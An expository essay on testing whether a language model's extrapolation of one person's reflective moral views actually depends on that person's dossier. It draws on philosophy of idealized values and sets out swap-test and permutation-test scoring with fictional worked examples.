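# Testing whether an AI's extrapolation of a person's values depends on that person

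## What is being tested, and why a plausible answer is not enough

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want, or would judge to be right, if that person knew more and had thought for longer. A daughter does this when she chooses treatment for a father who can no longer speak by asking what he would have chosen had he understood his condition. People can now try the same thing with a language model. A user gives the model interviews, letters or survey answers from one person and asks what that person would conclude about a moral question after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. The model's answer is an *extrapolated judgment*. The person's *reflective view* is what he or she would in fact conclude. Because researchers almost never observe the reflective view, an extrapolated judgment can pass as accurate for a long time while having little to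 do with that person.

The best-known statement of the idea, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is about humanity as a whole. It starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from one missing fact to a whole outlook, and from Fred to everyone. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together, to the extent that the resulting wishes agree. He proposed it as the starting goal for a future superintelligent AI.

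The single-person version drops the collective part. Someone tells an AI system, in effect, "do what I would have wanted you to do", where "I" means the person after they have had time to think. Yudkowsky argued against building a superintelligence on individual volitions, because nobody could later revise the rules by which those volitions interact. His account of how to extrapolate one person still applies, and it includes a rough scale of distance. At short distance, the person would readily accept the conclusion once it was explained, as with Fred and the boxes. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, their present self would find it incomprehensible. Most contested moral questions are probably at medium distance, where asking the person today settles little.

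Yudkowsky also warned that a procedure's name doesn't guarantee what it does. Someone could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaces Fred with an imaginary potted plant and infers his wishes from the movement of the leaves. That process is obviously wrong, but a language model's answer about Fred is much harder to dismiss because it is well written and mentions his life.

### How a language model attempts it

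In practice, the model receives a *dossier* (material about one person), a question, and an instruction to imagine that person better informed and more reflective. A dossier contains much less information than the complete readout of Fred's brain that Yudkowsky supposed a superintelligence might work from.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose a "digital ethical twin", a model further trained on one person's record. The record could include written reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas, and perhaps behavioural data. The twin would tell its user what someone with that history would probably prioritise and decide, and give its reasons and degree of confidence. Given enough data, it would also project how the user's values may develop, which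 is close to extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense. The proposal is theoretical, and Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested such abilities in giving personal moral guidance.

Working systems use simpler material. *ExpertIVS* (2026) takes one respondent's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and has a model in the role of an ethicist condense the moral ones into a short profile that lists core principles, then attitudes to dishonesty, personal freedom, violence, privacy and corruption. The model is told not to repeat the original questions or answers. Such a profile is easy to use, but the model has already interpreted the person before it predicts anything. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) keeps the original answers. In one of its prompts, the model sees a list of a person's replies to moral questions and has to choose the option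 that fits them best, "regardless of your own opinion".

Both designs concern the values a person expresses now. Using them for reflective views also assumes that if a model can use someone's present answers to predict their answer to a new question, it can also predict what they would think after new evidence and a year of argument. There is some reason to doubt this, because the text models learn from contains a great deal about what people think but very little about what particular private individuals concluded after reflecting under good conditions. When the dossier doesn't cover a question, a model asked for a wiser version of someone may have little to draw on except how writers generally imagine wise people sound.

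### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are fictional. Ana nursed her father through the last year of motor neurone disease. Her dossier contains a long interview and two letters to a newspaper, in which she argues that he had a right to a doctor's help in ending his life and that the law denied him that right. Ben runs a home for disabled adults. In his interview, he keeps coming back to residents who apologise for being a burden, and he believes that no doctor should ever help a patient to die.

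A tester gives a model each dossier in turn and asks what the person would think about legalising assisted dying if they spent a year studying the evidence from countries that allow it and talking with thoughtful people on every side. The model answers that Ana would support a narrow law for terminally ill adults of sound mind, with two independent doctors, a waiting period and more money for palliative care. It gives the same position for Ben, though Ana's answer mentions her father and Ben's mentions his residents.

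Both answers could be right. Perhaps a year of study would bring the two people together, though whether reflective views converge in this way is disputed. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), for instance, rejects the view that all disagreement comes down to misunderstanding. But the model may instead have given its own answer both times, and the tester can look for this by asking the same question with no dossier. The answer a model gives when it has no information about the person is the *model default*. If that answer is also the narrow law with two doctors and a waiting period, the tester should suspect that the model has answered for itself all three times. Presenting the model default, or something close to it, as a person's extrapolated judgment is *substitution*. The word describes the output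 and implies no intention to deceive.

A model can have several candidates for its default answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models three questions about an observer who could report what someone has done: whether reporting is right, whether people report, and "Do you report?" These ask for an ethical stance, a forecast of human conduct, and the model's own choice, and the answers need not agree. A question about what some unnamed person would conclude on reflection might draw on any of them. To measure the default, the tester should therefore keep the wording of the extrapolation question and remove only the dossier. Asking the model for its own opinion of assisted dying could produce a different answer and cause the tester to miss substitution.

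Substitution can also be partial. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) assigned personas to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had it judge moral dilemmas on a scale where scores below 3 lean towards blaming the person who tells the story. The mean was 2.86 with no persona. Personas shifted the judgments, but the mean for every persona in the comparison also stayed below 3. These results would fit a model with a default judgment that personas only partly change, but they don't prove it. The personas were only labels, and the experiment didn't measure the present or reflective views of real people. People of all those kinds might lean towards blame too.

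### Why the reasons do not settle it

An explanation that mentions Ana's father will usually reassure a reader who doubts the verdict on her, but a rich life story can support several answers to a hard question. Her father's death is a reason to legalise assisted dying, but also a reason for caution, since Ana saw how exhausted and suggestible a dying man can be. Ben's residents are a reason for a ban, but equally for a narrow law with safeguards written for people like them. Anyone who had settled on the moderate verdict in advance could find details to support it in either dossier within minutes, and a language model can do so in seconds.

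The presence of a detail in the explanation shows that the model made use of it in writing the explanation. Whether the detail shaped the verdict is a counterfactual matter: had the detail been different, with everything else the same, would the verdict have been different? Write *v*(*d*) for the verdict the model returns with dossier *d*, and ∅ for an empty dossier. If

*v*(Ana) = *v*(Ben) = *v*(∅),

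then the choice between these dossiers, or of no dossier, made no difference to the verdict, however much of Ana's or Ben's life appears in the paragraphs around it. (Models often vary from one run to the next on an identical prompt, so a serious comparison needs repeated runs and a proper score.) Giubilini and colleagues would have their ethical twin list the factors behind its advice and the weight of each, so that the user can judge it. Such a list gives the user something to argue with. But the list too is text that the model generates, and it could be just as fluent with the weights wrong.

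An error is harder to notice when the answer is moderate. People expect reflection to produce balance, so a balanced answer looks like the product of reflection. If the model had said that Ben would come to favour assisted dying on demand, his friends would have objected at once. The narrow law is close to what either of them might say after a long conversation, so nobody objects, even if it is wrong.

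### When the answer should change and when it should stay the same

Testing a model by altering its input is an established method, but most of the familiar tests check for the opposite of what the case of Ana and Ben requires. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows two kinds of test from software engineering. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one person's name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the sentiment the model assigns to it. In a *directional expectation test*, the change should affect the output in a known way, so adding "You are lame." to the tweet must not make the assigned sentiment more positive. For both kinds, the tester needs to know only how two outputs should relate, not the correct answer, which is a large advantage when the correct answer is a reflective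 view that nobody has observed.

The same edit can belong to either kind, depending on how it affects the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues had two language models judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates. When they put the same new name into both questions, the judgment should have stayed the same, but the models failed in 11.8 and 9.4 per cent of cases. When they changed the name in only one question, the two questions were no longer duplicates, and the models failed in 35.1 and 30.1 per cent of cases.

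If the tester changes Ana's name to Hannah but keeps her letters, the model's answer should stay the same. If the tester replaces her letters with Ben's interview, the answer should change, provided there is reason to think that Ana and Ben would still differ after reflection. A model that gives everyone the same moderate paragraph passes the first test perfectly, because its answers don't depend on the person at all.

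Some edits are harder to classify. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites moral dilemmas so that the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, or reports that friends agree, without changing the events or outcomes. Such a sentence should arguably carry little weight when a model gives its own moral judgment. In a dossier, however, it is evidence about the person, because a narrator who relies on friends' approval may reflect differently from one who does not. Group labels are also hard to classify. If the dossier gives Ben's religion, that is evidence about his values, but a model that responds to the label and ignores his interview has extrapolated the values of a stereotype.

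Fairness research shows how far sameness has dominated. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on treating social groups alike. Yet some questions have answers that differ by group: the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. They therefore built eight sets of 2,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups and half for equal treatment. If *A* is the number of correct distinctions in the first half, and *W* the number of times the model singles out a group in the second half, where it should not, their two measures are

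difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*).

A model that always draws a distinction, and draws it correctly whenever one is due, scores a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. The second measure therefore penalises drawing distinctions where none is due. A test of extrapolated judgments needs a similar guard against answers that change whenever the dossier changes.

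Two of the ten models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Prompts telling a model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it. Wang and colleagues studied groups, and their answer keys reflect law, statistics and declared value commitments, so the results are not about any individual's present or reflective views. But they make it plausible that training and prompting for equal treatment could also make a model ignore differences between individuals that it should take into account.

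In later work on newer models, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on an easy rule of equal treatment when they must recognise a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. Separating the two steps produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. By analogy, a model might give identical answers for Ana and Ben because of the prompt, even if it can tell them apart, so a failed test is evidence against the model and its instructions together. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting the first step did not reliably improve the final decision and sometimes made it worse. A model can correctly identify what sets a case apart and still not use it in the decision, and Ana's paragraph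 about her father may conceal that failure.

### Four checks

Four kinds of comparison can narrow that gap, though reading the answers more closely will not close it. In the most direct, a *person swap*, the tester replaces Ana's dossier with Ben's, keeps the question and the model fixed, and checks whether the answer from each person's own dossier fits that person better than the answer from the other dossier does. Testers can also choose or write a *contrasting pair* of dossiers that differ in a stated way, usually in the values they express, and check whether the answer changes to match. With many people, they can compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread among the people themselves, since a model that keeps giving its default answer will make a divided population look more alike than it is. Finally, they can compare each answer with what the person actually says, which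 in most studies so far means the person's current views.

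## What theories of idealized values predict: when should two people's answers differ?

A tester who swaps Ana's and Ben's dossiers will mark a model down for giving them both the same answer about assisted dying. This is fair only if Ana and Ben would still disagree after their year of study. Philosophers have long disagreed about such cases.

Some notation helps in comparing their theories. Write *R*(Ana, *k*) for the view Ana would reach on some question if she reflected by procedure *k*, which covers what she learns, in what order, and whom she talks to. On a theory of full convergence,

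*R*(Ana, *k*) = *R*(Ben, *k*)

for every question and any two people, provided *k* is good enough. A more modest theory has the equation hold for some questions only, perhaps those about right and wrong. If differences can last, the equation can fail on any question, however good *k* is.

### What a better-informed Ana would want

On a full-information account, as Norlin (1995) summarises it in a review, something is good for Ana roughly if she would choose it for her own life once she understood her circumstances and the different lives open to her, by both thinking about and imagining them. Her fully informed self is her "Ideal Advisor".

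Richard Brandt proposed a psychological version of this idea. Under his test, quoted in Murphy (1999), a desire is rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy", which means confronting one's desires with the relevant information. Suppose Ana wants the law changed partly because she believes nothing could have eased her father's breathlessness. If a palliative doctor showed her that something could have, and she took this in fully, that part of her desire might fade, in which case it would not count as rational under Brandt's test.

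Peter Railton's version asks what a fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to want, in the actual Ana's situation. A fully informed Ana has no reason to visit a hospice to learn about it, since she already knows everything a visit could teach her, but she may well want the uninformed Ana to go. So "what would Ana want if she knew everything?" and "what would a fully informed Ana advise her to want?" can have different correct answers when the choice involves gaining information. A tester who switches between these wordings may think the model is at fault when its answers differ only because the question changed.

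Neither account requires two people to agree. Both start with what a person already cares about and correct it with information, so differences caused by ignorance should shrink, while differences in what people care about may remain. Both also concern a person's own good, so applying them to assisted dying takes a further step, because that is a moral question about everybody.

### Would ideal reasoners agree?

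The philosopher Michael Smith made a much bolder claim in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, and that nobody has genuine reasons for action unless this is so. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999), which attacks this claim, describes Smith's fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options vividly, making no mistakes about means and ends, being free of depression and apathy, and caring whether one's desires are coherent and justified. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith explains that the claim had to cover every possible being, because agreement among actual people could be an accident of what they happen to want.

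Smith's convergence allows people to have different tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he treats that preference as part of his circumstances, and he can agree that anyone who preferred wine would have a reason to visit a good wine bar. Ana and Ben could therefore fully converge in Smith's sense and still want different music at their bedsides. If two dossiers record different tastes, no theory in this dispute predicts that reflection must merge them, so moral convergence doesn't justify a model's merging them.

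Smith's evidence for expecting agreement beyond that was mostly historical: moral argument tends to lead people to agree, and it has ended disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) draws an analogy with a priori beliefs, which people can justify by thought alone. It argues that if these are the beliefs we would all share once our beliefs were as informed, coherent and unified as possible, we have just as much reason to expect our desires to converge. The analogy won't persuade anyone who doubts that the beliefs would converge. The two cases also differ in a way Smith himself brings out, since basic desires, unlike beliefs, apparently can't be true or false.

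Sobel thinks the history of moral agreement proves little. Much past agreement came from arguments that got facts or logic wrong, or that were aimed at people in no position to object. Often the parties already agreed on a great deal because they shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. To support his view, Smith would need a series of cases in which facts and reasoning led people from radically different cultures to agree.

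Sobel also uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Disliking spinach is a taste, because someone who dislikes it is happy to eat it if he comes to like it. Opposing cruelty is an ideal, because someone who opposes it wants not to be cruel even if he would enjoy it. Ben's objection to doctors helping patients to die is also an ideal. If he imagined himself growing comfortable with the practice, he would think he had become a worse man. Smith's kind of convergence would require everyone to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share the ideals. These include personal ideals about what sort of person to be, which people often hold without thinking that reason demands them of anyone.

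Two people can also agree on a general value but want different things in a specific case. Ana and Ben, for example, both want dying people to be treated with dignity. A model can make almost any two people appear to agree by answering vaguely, so the tester should ask about a particular bill. People can agree about each other's reasons while wanting opposite things. On the view Sobel calls Humean, a person's reasons come from her own properly informed desires, so a fully rational Ana and Ben could agree that she has reason to campaign for the bill and that he has reason to campaign against it.

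Thirty years after his book, Smith calls his attempt to establish convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and reject them for reasons they each find satisfactory. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, someone who grounds morality in principles people could justify to one another. We couldn't say which of them reasoned from bad premises without already knowing which conclusion is right. But Smith hasn't given up on moral agreement, and now argues from the nature of agency that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations.

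If the new argument works, the right moral conclusion would follow from features that Ana shares with every other reflective agent, so a model could reach it without reading her dossier. Presenting the model's default answer as her extrapolated judgment would still be substitution, but the answer could be true of her, provided that her own reflection led her to the same conclusion.

Some positions fall in between. Sobel notes that Smith could drop convergence on desires in general and still hope for agreement about right and wrong. In *Position*, a paper on what values developers should build into AI, Kazeev and Phan (2026) distinguish factual claims, which can be checked against an external benchmark, from tradeoffs such as growth against conservation or the individual against the group, where no benchmark makes one side correct. The paper isn't a theory of reflection, but its distinction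 suggests that people who reflect would agree on factual questions and may still differ on these tradeoffs.

Those who expect people's values to keep differing after reflection also face a difficulty. Someone could want other people to suffer, for its own sake, without having any false beliefs or inconsistent desires. If reflection only corrects and orders what a person already cares about, he could still want this however long he reflected. Defenders of the view usually accept this, and say that the rest of us can oppose him without proving that he made a mistake.

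### Agreement and settlement

The outcome of this dispute also determines how much coherent extrapolated volition would contain, since Yudkowsky's proposal relies on the points where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Leibo and colleagues think this kind of project starts from the wrong picture of society. They believe societies hold together despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because they have ways of resolving conflict. They also think the search for a deeper shared objective may end with one group imposing its values on others.

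Sarma (2017) argues in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the proposal doesn't need complete agreement, only outcomes that everyone finds satisfactory within the resources available. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but may well have a conflict if there is only one. A national law looks more like the single apple, because Ana and Ben can't each have their own. An exemption for homes like Ben's might give each of them some of what they want.

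Sarma's reply affects how a tester should interpret the narrow law with two doctors and a waiting period. Ana and Ben might both be able to live with that law even if, after a year of study, she still thought it too strict and he still thought it wrong. The law would then be a compromise between them rather than either person's reflective view. A model that presents it as each person's reflective view will look wise, but it has described what they could both accept instead of what each would think.

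Kazeev and Phan object that coherent extrapolated volition still defines correctness as what humanity would want, so applying it requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. A system using this definition would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would endorse a well-meant deception. They prefer fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish can override, and they point out that extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence. Critics call such standards a Western inheritance. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of the standards comes from within a tradition, but reply that each one can be checked against something other than popular preference.

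Their complaint also applies to the single-person case. A tester can check the facts in Ana's extrapolated judgment, but can check its verdict only against what Ana would conclude, which the tester doesn't know.

### Why the same result can mean opposite things

If a model gives identical answers for Ana and Ben, it may have substituted its own view, or it may have correctly worked out that the two would converge. The less likely they were to converge, the more a tester should suspect substitution.

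Suppose a faithful model always reports a person's reflective view, while a substituting model gives everyone the same answer. Let *c* be the probability that the two reflective views coincide on this question. The faithful model then gives identical answers with probability *c*, and the substituting model with probability 1, so identical answers are

1 / *c*

times as likely under substitution. A tester who thinks convergence improbable, and sets *c* at 0.1, should treat identical answers as ten times likelier to come from the substituting model. At *c* = 0.9 the ratio is about 1.1, and the test has told the tester almost nothing.

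Comparing the answers with the model default doesn't settle whether the model ignored the dossiers. If all careful people really would converge, a model that had worked out where they would end up could give the same answer with or without a dossier.

Different answers are just as hard to read. Imagine a stereotyping model that looks only at Ben's occupation and ignores his interview, and suppose it gives Ana and Ben different answers with probability 0.8. The faithful model does so with probability 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.1 this is 0.9 against 0.8, so a difference barely separates the two models. At *c* = 0.9 it is 0.1 against 0.8, and a difference is eight times likelier to come from stereotyping. Anyone who expects strong convergence should therefore find it suspicious when a model gives Ana and Ben different answers. (Random variation between runs can produce a difference too.)

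These probabilities are invented, but the dependence on *c* is real. Experiments on the model alone cannot measure *c*, because *c* is a fact about people.

### Correcting a fact

A tester can make some progress without knowing *c* by choosing disagreements whose causes are clear. For example, a third fictional person, Carla, works with Ben and opposes an assisted dying bill only because she has read that it covers disabled people who aren't dying. The bill actually covers only patients with less than six months to live. Ben opposes it because he believes no doctor should ever help a patient to die.

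The tester first asks the model for each person's present view of the bill, then gives it the bill's actual wording along with each dossier and asks again. On a scale of support from 0 to 10, a model that follows the dossiers might give these (made-up) scores:

| Person | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 |
| Carla | 2 | 7 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |

The gap between Ana and Carla falls from 6 to 1, because it rested on a mistake. The gap between Ana and Ben stays at 7, because his reason doesn't depend on the wording of the bill. A substituting model will probably fail to reproduce this pattern. It may give all three people similar scores from the start, or it may shift Ben's score along with Carla's because informed people in its training text tend to sound moderate. The tester should also try a true but irrelevant fact, such as the number of pages in the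 bill. If the gaps also shrink then, the model is treating any new information as a cue to compromise.

The remedy assumes that the tester has found the real reason for a disagreement. People often give a factual reason for a view they hold on other grounds. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that people mix up moral and factual claims and find ideologically convenient claims more probable. Carla might read the bill, accept that she was wrong about it, and then raise a different objection. One check is to ask her in advance what she would think if her belief about the bill turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan think such questions improve on ordinary feedback, but only partly, because people's existing opinions can also bias their answers to hypotheticals.

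It also assumes that people agree more once they learn the same fact, but some facts make them disagree more. Suppose a survey found that most people who seek help to die fear dependence more than pain. Ana might take this as proof that the choice belongs to the patient, while Ben would be reminded of his residents apologising for being a burden. They would then be further apart than before.

A gap that remains doesn't prove a difference in basic values either. Ben may hold another mistaken belief that didn't come up in his interview, or there may be an argument he hasn't heard. Correcting one belief is also a small part of a year's reflection. Passing the test shows that a model can revise a present view in light of one fact. To infer that it can also work out a person's reflective views, a tester must assume that longer reflection works in much the same way, though it may also change what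 the person counts as a good reason.

### One person, several endpoints

So far *R*(Ana, *k*) has stood for a single view, but different good procedures may lead Ana to different views. Suppose she spends the first half of her year reading memoirs by dying patients and the second half reading disabled writers who oppose assisted dying. If she read the same books in the opposite order, she might finish with different views, because the early books would shape how she read the later ones. Loeb (1995) makes a related objection to Brandt, about how the information reaches the person. A table of survey results and a film about one patient could carry the same facts and leave Ana wanting different things. Loeb thinks Railton's account handles this better, but only by weakening the link between a person's good and what can motivate her, and he would abandon the whole approach.

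Full-information accounts seem to avoid the problem by having the person learn everything. Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes the ideal behind them as a bird's-eye view from which a person could take in all her possible lives, including how each would look from the inside. It is hard to see how Ana could have such a view, because ten years in a convent and ten years in emergency medicine would give her different sensibilities, and she might need each sensibility to appreciate the life that produced it.

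Rosati also denies that a fully informed self has authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's (1997) thesis on her work, Rosati argues that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the accounts can include them. If he is right, a dossier should record what Ana wishes she were like as well as how she usually reacts. Rosati further holds that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2011) examines five of her arguments for this and finds that none succeeds. These replies address whether an informed Ana should have authority, but they don't settle how many informed Anas there are.

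It is also unclear who should choose the procedure. Full information doesn't determine the choice, because a fully informed Ana must still decide how much weight to give a principle about autonomy when it clashes with her unease about a particular patient. The present Ana could choose, but she may be torn, and some people would choose a procedure that protects them from ever hearing the other side. An improved Ana could choose instead, but that requires first deciding which changes count as improvements. Her approval afterwards is weak evidence that the procedure was right, since people who have been successfully brainwashed also approve of what happened to them.

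Some philosophers hope that the procedures converge, so that any sensible year of reading would take Ana to roughly the same place. That may be true for many questions, but it is a guess about psychology. Others tolerate some vagueness. If every plausible version of Ana rejects a total ban, then a total ban is wrong by her standards, even if those versions disagree about how long the waiting period should be. Horne accepts that idealizing produces too many ideal selves to give a definite answer, and lets the actual person choose which ideal self to treat as an authority. He argues that some reflective people already deliberate this way. On his account, a model asked for Ana's reflective view should perhaps describe several and let her choose.

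Different reasonable procedures for idealizing Ana's values may give different answers, so a tester needs a set of acceptable answers for her, one for each procedure. But the larger the set, the more likely a model is to match one of them by luck or with its default answer. Fixing the procedure in the prompt helps, so that Ana and Ben get the same books in the same order. The tester can then change the order for Ana alone. If that changes the model's answer as much as replacing her dossier with Ben's does, the difference between Ana's and Ben's answers is weak evidence that the model used anything particular to either of them.

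## How a swap test is built and scored

A tester can run a person swap on two people, as with Ana and Ben, but a larger group makes it much easier to tell knowledge of a person from luck. With any number of people, the tester keeps the question, model, instructions and settings the same. The question should ask for a number, such as support for a particular assisted dying bill on a scale from 1 to 7, because a written paragraph is hard to score. The prompt should say "this person" instead of a name, because a model that receives Ben's interview and a question about Ana may react to the contradiction.

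The model then answers several times from each dossier, and the tester averages the runs. Next, the tester reassigns the dossiers so that nobody keeps their own, which mathematicians call a *derangement*, and compares how well the answers fit before and after. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed derangement for all its random swaps. The model in that study sorted news articles into categories using a user's earlier articles, so the study tested neither present nor reflective views, but the design would work for either.

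When everyone gets the same question, reassignment requires no extra runs, because the answer from Ben's dossier is the same number whether the tester scores it against Ben or against Ana. Let *m*ⱼ be the average answer from person *j*'s dossier, and *y*ᵢ the *reference answer* of person *i*, which is the human answer against which the tester scores the model. The error is

*e*(*i*, *j*) = |*m*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ|

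and the *swap contrast* is

*C* = (average of *e*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*) − (average of *e*(*i*, *i*) over all people).

*C* is positive when the model's answers fit people better with their own dossiers than with other people's. (With a measure of accuracy in place of error, the subtraction runs the other way.)

The tester also needs a rule for refusals and garbled answers. Romanova and colleagues count an output as valid only if it exactly matches one of the permitted labels, and they report the valid share for every condition. Otherwise, a swapped dossier might lower accuracy just by disrupting the format of the answers, and the drop would look like evidence that the model had used information about the right person.

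### Sensitivity and correctness

A swap test can measure two things. *Sensitivity* is whether the model's answers change when the dossier changes. To measure it, the tester compares how much answers typically differ between dossiers with how much they typically differ between repeated runs on the same dossier. *Correctness* is whether the answers shift towards the person the dossier describes. The swap contrast measures this and, unlike the sensitivity comparison, needs reference answers.

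Without reflective views to score against, testers may be able to establish only the sensitivity of a model's extrapolated judgments. They can use it to detect a model that gives everyone the same answer, but not to distinguish a model that understands Ana from one that reacts to her vocabulary. To score correctness, testers mostly have to compare the model's answers with people's present views, so the score is informative about reflective views only to the extent that present views predict them.

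The swap contrast also depends on people's reference answers differing. If Ana and Ben have the same reflective views, *y* is the same for both, and *C* is zero however well the model predicts their views. A tester should therefore report both the contrast and how much the reference answers vary.

### A worked example with three people

Suppose three people's reference answers on the 1 to 7 scale are 2 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. Given each person's own dossier, the model predicts 4 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. The table shows the error of each prediction against each person's reference answer.

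| | A's dossier (answer 4) | B's dossier (answer 5) | C's dossier (answer 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A (reference 2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Person B (reference 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Person C (reference 6) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The errors on the diagonal, where the model was given each person's own dossier, average 1.0. The other six cells average 2.0, so the swap contrast is 1.0. If the model had given the same answers in reverse order (6, 5 and 4), it would have been just as sensitive to the dossiers, but the contrast would have been −1.0.

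The model's answers (4, 5, 6) have a perfect correlation of 1 with the people's answers (2, 4, 6), because both sets are in the same order and evenly spaced. Correlation doesn't detect that the model's answers span 2 points instead of 4, or that their mean is 5 instead of 4. A tester who reported only the correlation would miss that the model moved A, who firmly opposes the bill, to the middle of the scale.

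Mean error alone can mislead in the opposite way. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) simulated people from their answers to more than 500 questions and compared the results with the same people's present answers to new ones. The paper gives the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while a model given full dossiers might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the one with full dossiers ranks the two people correctly. The swap contrast is 0 for the demographic model and 1 for the full-dossier model.

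### Could the match be luck?

The tester can use a *permutation test* to check whether a contrast might be due to chance. The test compares the error under the true matching of dossiers to people with the error under every other possible matching, including those in which some people keep their own dossier. With three people, there are six possible matchings, counting the true one. If the dossiers gave the model no information about who was who, the true matching would be no more likely than any other to have the lowest error.

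| Dossiers assigned to A, B, C | Total error | Total error after subtracting 1 from every answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 3 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 6 |

The correct matching ties for the lowest total with one that exchanges A and B. This happens because the model's answers are biased a point too high on average, so matching B with A's lower answer reduces the total by exactly as much as matching A with B's higher answer increases it. When the tester subtracts the bias, the answers become 3, 4 and 5, and only the correct matching has the lowest total. The subtraction is fair because it uses only the two group means, which are the same for every matching.

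Squared errors avoid the tie without any correction. The correct matching then totals 5 and the next best totals 9, because a constant added to every answer raises or lowers all the totals by the same amount. With squared errors the swap contrast also takes a simple form:

*C* = 2 × the covariance of *m* and *y* = 2*r* × (spread of *m*) × (spread of *y*),

where *r* is the correlation, both spreads are standard deviations, and the covariance and spreads use *n* − 1 as the divisor. In the example, this is 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4. A model can therefore have a small contrast because it orders people badly or because it barely separates them, and the tester should report *r* and the two spreads to show which.

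The *p*-value is the share of matchings that do at least as well as the correct one. With absolute errors and no correction, it is 2/6. After the correction it is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest value possible with three people but still well above the customary threshold of 0.05. Four people allow 24 matchings and a minimum of about 0.04, and five allow 120. With large groups, the tester takes a random sample of matchings. Asking A, B and C a hundred questions each would make the contrast more precise but would not add matchings, because all of one person's answers must be reassigned together.

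Adding more people doesn't remove a bias either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* that enlarging the simulated group reduced random variation but not systematic error in simulated survey answers and public reactions.

Claims that a model fits some people better than others need the same scepticism, because chance can produce large differences between users when each has only a few test items. Romanova and colleagues used about five items per user and found that the tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for roughly half the total effect of swapping. When they redrew every user's items from the common pool, so that users could differ only by chance, inequality on the usual index was almost unchanged, at 0.758 against 0.761 in the real data for the larger of two models. To show that a model fits Ana better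 than Ben, a tester needs many questions for each of them.

### Knowing people in general and knowing this person

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, when they tested how well one person could predict another's answers to a questionnaire. Lee Cronbach showed that the usual accuracy score mixed several abilities. His analysis is best known from a 1955 article, but it appeared a year earlier in a technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954). He divided a judge's squared error into four parts, and the same division works when the judge is a model.

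| Cronbach's component | What the judge can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Elevation | the average of all answers, over everyone and every question |
| Differential elevation | who tends to give higher or lower answers overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | which questions people in general answer higher or lower |
| Differential accuracy | how a particular person departs from the usual answer to a particular question, after allowing for the other three |

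Reassigning dossiers doesn't change the errors in elevation or stereotype accuracy ("stereotype" here means the group's norm and implies no prejudice), because the model's average answers and the people's stay the same. Any difference in squared error must therefore come from the two differential parts. Cronbach warned that one of these, differential elevation, sometimes reflects only how people use a scale, so it may be of little interest. If Ben circles low numbers on every questionnaire, a model could match him better than it matches Ana by picking up that habit. Subtracting each person's own average across questions removes this effect.

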